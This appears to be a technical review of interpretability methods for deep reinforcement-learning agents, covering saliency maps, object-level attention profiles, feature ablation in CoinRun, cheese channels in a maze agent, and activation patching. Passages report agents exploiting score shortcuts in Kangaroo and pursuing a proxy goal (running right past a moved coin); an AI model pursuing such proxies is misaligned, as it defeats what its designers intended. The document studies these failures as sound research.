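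But a fall in score does not always reveal a shortcut. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but can earn more points by punching monkeys on the lowest floor. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to do this instead of climbing. Removing the monkeys removes most of the points that such an agent has learned to earn. A score near zero then suggests that the agent never learned to climb, not that it was using the monkeys as a visual cue for something else.

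Blüml and colleagues subtract the random-play score from the agent's score in each version before comparing the two, but this hardly helps when random play earns few points in both. Reporting what the agent did, such as how often it reached the upper floors, would be more informative.

Broad changes are also hard to connect to a particular region of a saliency map. If the score collapses when the paddle and ball both turn red, the agent needed the original colour of at least one of them. To check a map that highlights only the ball, a researcher would have to recolour the two separately.

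### Adding up saliency over objects

To compare maps with behaviour more systematically, one can reduce each map to a few numbers. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues add up the saliency on all the pixels of each object. They mainly use relevance propagation, in two steps. They first pass the output's relevance back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that account for 90 per cent of it. Then they pass relevance from each of these units back to the pixels. An object $o$ gets the value

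$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, $S$ contains the units they kept, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the relevance that pixel $p$ receives from that unit. $P_o$ contains the object's pixels. The values for all the objects together form what they call a hierarchical attention profile.

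The experiment used the same 50 inputs for every Breakout agent throughout training, so any difference between two profiles must come from the networks. Ten agents were trained with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN (a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of future rewards), A2C and PPO. Early in training, before the agents' play had noticeably improved, all their profiles shifted from the bricks and the displayed score towards the ball and paddle. Later, the bricks' share rose to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20 per cent in A2C and PPO.

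The percentages are hard to interpret because a large object covers more pixels, and the saliency of each one adds to its total. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share of the saliency was higher even before training. Comparing algorithms avoids this problem because the wall of bricks is the same size for all of them.

They tested the difference by changing the colour of the bricks and computing the relative change in reward:

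$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of −1 means that the agent lost all its reward. During training, DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1, while A2C and PPO agents stayed close to 0. As a control, the researchers also recoloured the displayed score and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any algorithm. This rules out the explanation that DQN agents fail whenever that many pixels change colour.

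A further experiment changed the bricks' share without switching algorithms, by varying the size of the replay buffer. DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences in this buffer and learn from them repeatedly. The bricks' share was about 60 per cent with buffers of 100,000 or a million experiences, and about 25 per cent with the smallest buffers. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

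The results of Blüml and colleagues suggest that this may not apply to other DQN agents. Their DQN did slightly better when all the bricks became red, while the variant i-DQN fell from 259 points to 103. Since the top row of the wall is red in the original game, their change may have been milder. The agents also came from different training runs, and the replay-buffer experiment shows how much such details can matter.

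Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps, which again gave the bricks a large share for DQN and QR-DQN, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of relevance propagation. But they computed these maps for the whole last hidden layer, without the output weights that turn it into a value for each action, so the maps can't separate influence on the choice of move from influence on the expected score. A DQN uses that layer only to predict reward, which depends on the remaining bricks, so their large share is not surprising. Only the recolouring test shows that the bricks also affect how the DQN agents play.

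### The two-ball test

For the next experiment, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own version of Pong with three sets of rules. The first has one ball and the usual scoring. The second adds an extra ball worth no points. In the third, the agent gains a point for hitting the extra ball and loses one for missing it. The extra ball passes through the opponent's paddle.

The researchers computed profiles for 50 agents trained under each set of rules. When the extra ball was worthless, the original ball had the larger share of the profile, though the extra ball still had some. When the extra ball earned points, it had the larger share. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share in their group's profile. Those that had trained with a worthless extra ball still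 hit it some of the time.

The researchers also trained agents with the colours of the balls swapped. Each group's profile still favoured the same ball, so brightness alone did not explain which ball the maps highlighted.

The behaviour is harder to interpret because the program keeps the opponent's paddle level with the original ball, which creates the same shortcut as in ordinary Pong. An agent that seems to choose the original ball may instead be following the opponent's paddle, which also appears in the profiles. Freezing the opponent during the trials would distinguish between the two explanations.

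### Why agreement between groups is weaker evidence

In the two-ball test, the maps and the behaviour agree, but anyone who knew which ball earned more could have predicted both. The agreement shows that the method picks up a difference between the groups, but not that a particular agent's map correctly identifies what led to a particular move.

The Breakout comparison is a stronger test, because nobody could have predicted the agents' sensitivity to brick colour from the rules. But it compares only four algorithms, two of which turned out to be fragile, and a random guess at which two would be right one time in six. Training ten agents with each algorithm makes the averages more reliable but does not add algorithms. It would help to know whether, among the ten DQN agents, those whose saliency maps gave the bricks the largest share also had the largest drop in performance when the colour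 changed.

Averages can also be right when every individual map is wrong. Suppose a network depends only on the ball in half of all frames and only on the bricks in the other half. A method that assigns 50 per cent to each in every frame would produce the correct average.

To test a saliency map for one agent and one frame, a researcher could pick two objects of similar size, one bright on the map and one dark, and predict that changing the bright one is more likely to alter the agent's move. The researcher would then change each object separately in the game. After repeating this over many frames, the researcher could compare the success rate of these predictions with that of a simpler rule, such as always choosing the object nearest to the player. If the map did no better, it would add nothing to what a viewer could guess from the screen.

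A comparison between groups of agents can take the place of such a test, as in one experiment by Beylier and colleagues. They trained agents to make a simulated arm press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The arm's joint sensors had more weight than vision in the agents' profiles, and the researchers suspected that the agents had learned fixed movements because the buttons never moved. They then trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random. The buttons had a larger share in these agents' profiles (p = 0.009), but the new agents performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the first group.

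This shows that the training environment affects the maps, but the suspicion was about how the original agents press the buttons. Running those agents with the buttons moved would test it directly. If they have learned fixed movements, they should keep reaching for the old positions.

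## Following the influence through hidden layers

A pixel map doesn't show what happens between the screen and the output. If a buzzsaw is bright on the map, the network may contain something that detects buzzsaws, or it may respond to any patch of grey, and the map can look the same in both cases. To learn more, researchers attribute the output to the activations in a hidden layer (the values its units take on a given frame) and then change the network in that layer. A researcher who thinks that one channel (the grid of outputs from a single filter) detects buzzsaws can predict that removing it will make the agent run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. The prediction fails if the agent still avoids buzzsaws or starts dying in other ways.

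### Finding the features of a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made such predictions about an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. The network receives one 64-by-64 colour image at a time and has no memory, so the game shows the character's speed as two shaded squares in a corner of the image. The coin is the only reward, so the state value estimates the probability of finishing the level, with a discount for the time it takes.

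They analysed the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, in four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand frames of play and use integrated gradients to divide the state value among the layer's channels and positions, with a baseline in which every activation is zero.
2. Arrange the scores in a matrix $M$ with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Positive and negative scores go into separate rows, because the next step requires numbers that are not negative.
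3. Find two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to the original, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a feature, a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each feature at each position.
4. Label each feature by looking at the parts of the screen where it is strongest.

Most features were close to single channels. Their labels included "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and the less specific "agent or enemy moving right". Factorising the activations also gave recognisable features, but a channel can be active without affecting the output. Factorising the attributions favours channels that do affect it.

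A baseline of zero makes more sense here than a black screen does for pixels, since a zero activation means that a filter has detected nothing. A channel that responds to a gap in the floor is active at the gap and can receive a score, even if the gap itself is black. But an inactive channel always scores zero, as a black pixel does, even if the network's choice of action depends on that channel being inactive.

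Hilton and colleagues used the features to study the levels that the agent failed, about one in 200. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the agent, which had no memory, steered into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. They also searched for frames where the outcome differed sharply from the critic's prediction. In one frame, the state value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the crouching character activated the buzzsaw feature. A pixel map might have highlighted both shapes, but a viewer would have had to guess which features they had activated. Hilton and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how often the method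 explains a failure.

### Blinding the agent to one obstacle

To remove a feature, they edited the weights of the next layer. If $v$ is the list of 32 numbers that defines the feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

deletes the part of any activation that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ therefore makes that layer insensitive to the feature. Since most features were nearly single channels, this amounts roughly to disconnecting one channel. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character collided with when it failed:

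| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit serves as a control for the other. Removing the enemy feature did not change how often buzzsaws killed the agent, so losing a channel does not simply make the agent play worse overall. The attributions explained only the state value, but the actor and the critic share these layers, and the collisions show that the actor depended on the features too.

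Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. But when the left-moving enemy feature was removed, the number of levels in which a right-moving enemy killed the agent rose from 12 to 97. The researchers point out that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to detect an enemy moving left and then hit it on its way back. The channel may also detect some right-moving enemies. Recording each enemy's direction when it first came into view would help distinguish these explanations.

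The edit also only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures by about 12 percentage points, which is 39 per cent of the roughly 32-point increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this share to around 50 per cent at most before other abilities suffered. The network evidently has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the analysis did not find.

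### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret, and they found no interpretable features unless the network was trained on many game levels. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the layer they could interpret detects objects. From this they formed the diversity hypothesis: features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. When the data vary little, a network can succeed with features that fit only the game levels it was trained on, and people have no reason to find such features meaningful.

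To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network by whether they kept to the same kind of object and whether the attributions made sense. The table averages the results:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
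| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The overall trend is hard to dismiss, but the judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, the two researchers' scores were 52.5 and 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorised its levels produces a smoother graph of the state value. They stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

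Some of their own evidence suggests that diversity is not enough. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen unit, a technique that works well on classifiers of photographs, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated graphics did not help. The network's design also matters. They had reduced the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. A deeper network trained on the same levels might therefore be much less readable.

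### A coin that never moved

The coin is always at the far right of the level in the original game, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a slightly later version with the coin in its usual place, then moved it. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

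Training could not separate the two causes, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right earn the same reward on every training level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent collect them anywhere.

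Much of this does not show in the score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent because the coin often lies along the way.

Langosco and colleagues also found, over 950 images, that the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the researchers acknowledge that the maps alone don't settle whether the coin matters somewhat. They then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept running right all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, so even a perfect explanation of the critic's estimate would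 have given the wrong account of the agent's behaviour.

The same ambiguity affects the coin feature of Hilton and colleagues, who note that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If the state value should rise by 2 points there, a network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give similar estimates on ordinary levels but very different attributions. Deleting the coin feature also would not show what the agent is pursuing unless the test included levels with a moved coin, because on ordinary levels an agent that only runs right would do just as well without the feature.

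### The cheese channels of a maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these agents, for which the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent, drawn as a mouse, sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

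About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye with the cheese in different places and found eleven that tracked its position. Like the cheese probes that Oozeer and colleagues trained on their bilinear agent, this inspection shows only that the layer contains the information. To test whether the mouse uses it, Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

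Next, they set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, although the edit had touched one activation out of 32,768. To measure how far this control reached, they took the only direct route to each square, $n$ steps long, and computed

$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $a_i$ is the move along the route from square $s_i$. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are typical probabilities per step and not success rates. On a ten-step route, 0.647 per step gives about a 1.3 per cent chance of walking the whole route without a deviation, and 0.695 gives 2.6 per cent, though a mouse that strays may still arrive later.

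Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the eleven channels do not capture.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and the mouse often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect, so an edit that changes behavior in one direction may not work in reverse.

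### Swapping activations between runs

Replacing activations with those from another run is the technique of activation patching. It has several other names, including interchange intervention and causal tracing, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the position of the cheese, and runs the network on both. The experimenter then repeats one run, overwrites a chosen activation with its value from the other, and lets the later layers compute the output as usual. If the activation is $a$ in the first run and $a+\delta$ in the second, and $F$ is the output as a function of that activation, the effect is

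$$\Delta = F(a+\delta) - F(a)$$

The result of a swap can depend on its direction. The Pong agent described earlier goes up if it sees either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Suppose a separate channel detects each object. Copying the ball channel from a normal frame into a run where both objects are missing makes the agent go up, so that channel is sufficient. Copying an empty ball channel into the normal run does not change the action, because the other channel still detects the paddle. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda regards sufficiency as the stronger evidence but considers both tests useful.

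Every patch needs its own run, so testing each activation in the maze layer separately would take 32,768 runs for one pair of mazes. Attribution patching, which Nanda's article introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta = \delta\cdot\nabla_a F(a)$$

This is close to gradient times input, with the other run taking the place of zero. Like any linear approximation, it can fail when $\delta$ is large. Suppose the output is $F(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, so a channel has no effect until its activation exceeds 1:

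| Change in the activation | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| From 3 to 0 | −2 | 1 × (−3) = −3 |

In the first row, the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching misses the channel. In the second, it overestimates the channel's effect.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that language models produce misses of this kind, and others caused by cancellation. An activation might raise the output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the approximation exaggerates the second path by 11 per cent, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundred times too small. They recommend actually patching the highest-scoring components. This catches false alarms but not misses, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

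*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in language models to nonlinearity in the layers after the patch. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of the output, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives. In their tests, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in an eight-billion-parameter model. But the method assumes a smooth output. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at 0 is zero, so the extra term adds nothing in a single step. Many game-playing networks consist of ReLUs and max-pooling, so they have the same problem. Averaging the gradient over the whole change, as integrated gradients does, gives the correct effect of 2 in the ReLU example.

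### How well the approximation held for two robot policies

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the estimates with real patching in two robot policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. They altered the written instruction, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then restored the original activations in one layer at a time and measured the change in the error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. The table shows how closely the estimated effects followed the true ones:

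| Policy | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching was thus a good substitute for measuring the effects directly in GR00T N1.7 but nearly useless in π0.5. The worst estimates had the wrong sign. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were strongly negative, from about −0.05 to −0.35. A negative value means that restoring the layer brought the movement closer to the demonstration, so attribution patching missed layers that carry the instruction.

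Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation gets worse further from the output, as more nonlinear layers intervene. This can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's has only 18. They also report that, for the other changes to the instruction, the estimates for π0.5 were reasonable in early layers and fell increasingly short in later ones, the opposite of what they suggest. Until someone finds the cause, researchers have to check a sample of real patches for each new network.

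*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used real patching and then tested the result by redesigning a policy. In MolmoBot, the module that generates movements reads from all 36 layers of a vision-language model. Patching its connection to layer 24 alone moved the robot's planned path more than halfway towards the other object. The researchers then trained a policy with only the connections to layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 trials, compared with 46.9 per cent for the full version. When they adapted the existing policy to use a single connection, the success rate was 44.5 per cent with layer 24 and 17.8 per cent with layer 12.

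The comparison with layer 12 makes this a demanding test, since patching had singled out layer 24 in advance. However, the network could reorganise during retraining, so although the result shows that these connections are enough for a good policy, the original policy may still have used the other 33.

### What edits to hidden layers leave open

An edit can have side effects that the experimenter did not think to measure. Mini and colleagues looked for some by averaging the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

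| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese moved. But more than two thirds of their effect remained when the cheese stayed in place. Averaging over all squares probably understates the role of the cheese, since the right move at most squares may not depend on where the cheese is. Even so, someone who saw only the successful changes of route would think the channels much more specialised than they are.

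Backup pathways create the opposite risk, because editing a part the network normally uses may then change nothing. Interchangeable cheese channels would hide each other's influence, as the ball and paddle channels did. Later layers may also compensate for a damaged signal, which language-model researchers call self-repair. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest self-repair as a possible reason for the negative effects they estimated in some late layers, but in their formula a negative effect means that the original activation reduced the error, which can happen without self-repair. Removing channels in groups can expose a backup, but a layer of 128 channels has too many possible groups to test them all.

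Finally, an edit can put the network into a state that never occurs in play. In a maze without cheese, setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 produces the pattern for cheese in that channel but not in the other ten. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even swapping natural values can cause this. Suppose two activations, plotted against each other, always stay within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first from a run at (1, 0) and the second from a run at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. The paper also shows that three common methods of intervention produce unnatural activations in practice.

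This is harmless if the later layers do not respond to the difference. But it can activate a pathway that normal play never uses, and that pathway may happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. This could in principle explain the mouse's change of route after the +5.5 edit, so the swaps between real mazes are important as a second source of evidence.

A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), includes a check for such states. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations in normal runs and flags a patched activation if

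$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} > 2$$

The threshold should depend on the size of the component, because this distance grows with the number of activations. For eleven normally distributed activations, about 97 per cent of ordinary states would exceed a threshold of 2. A researcher can find a better threshold by running the same check on ordinary play and choosing a value that few unedited frames exceed.
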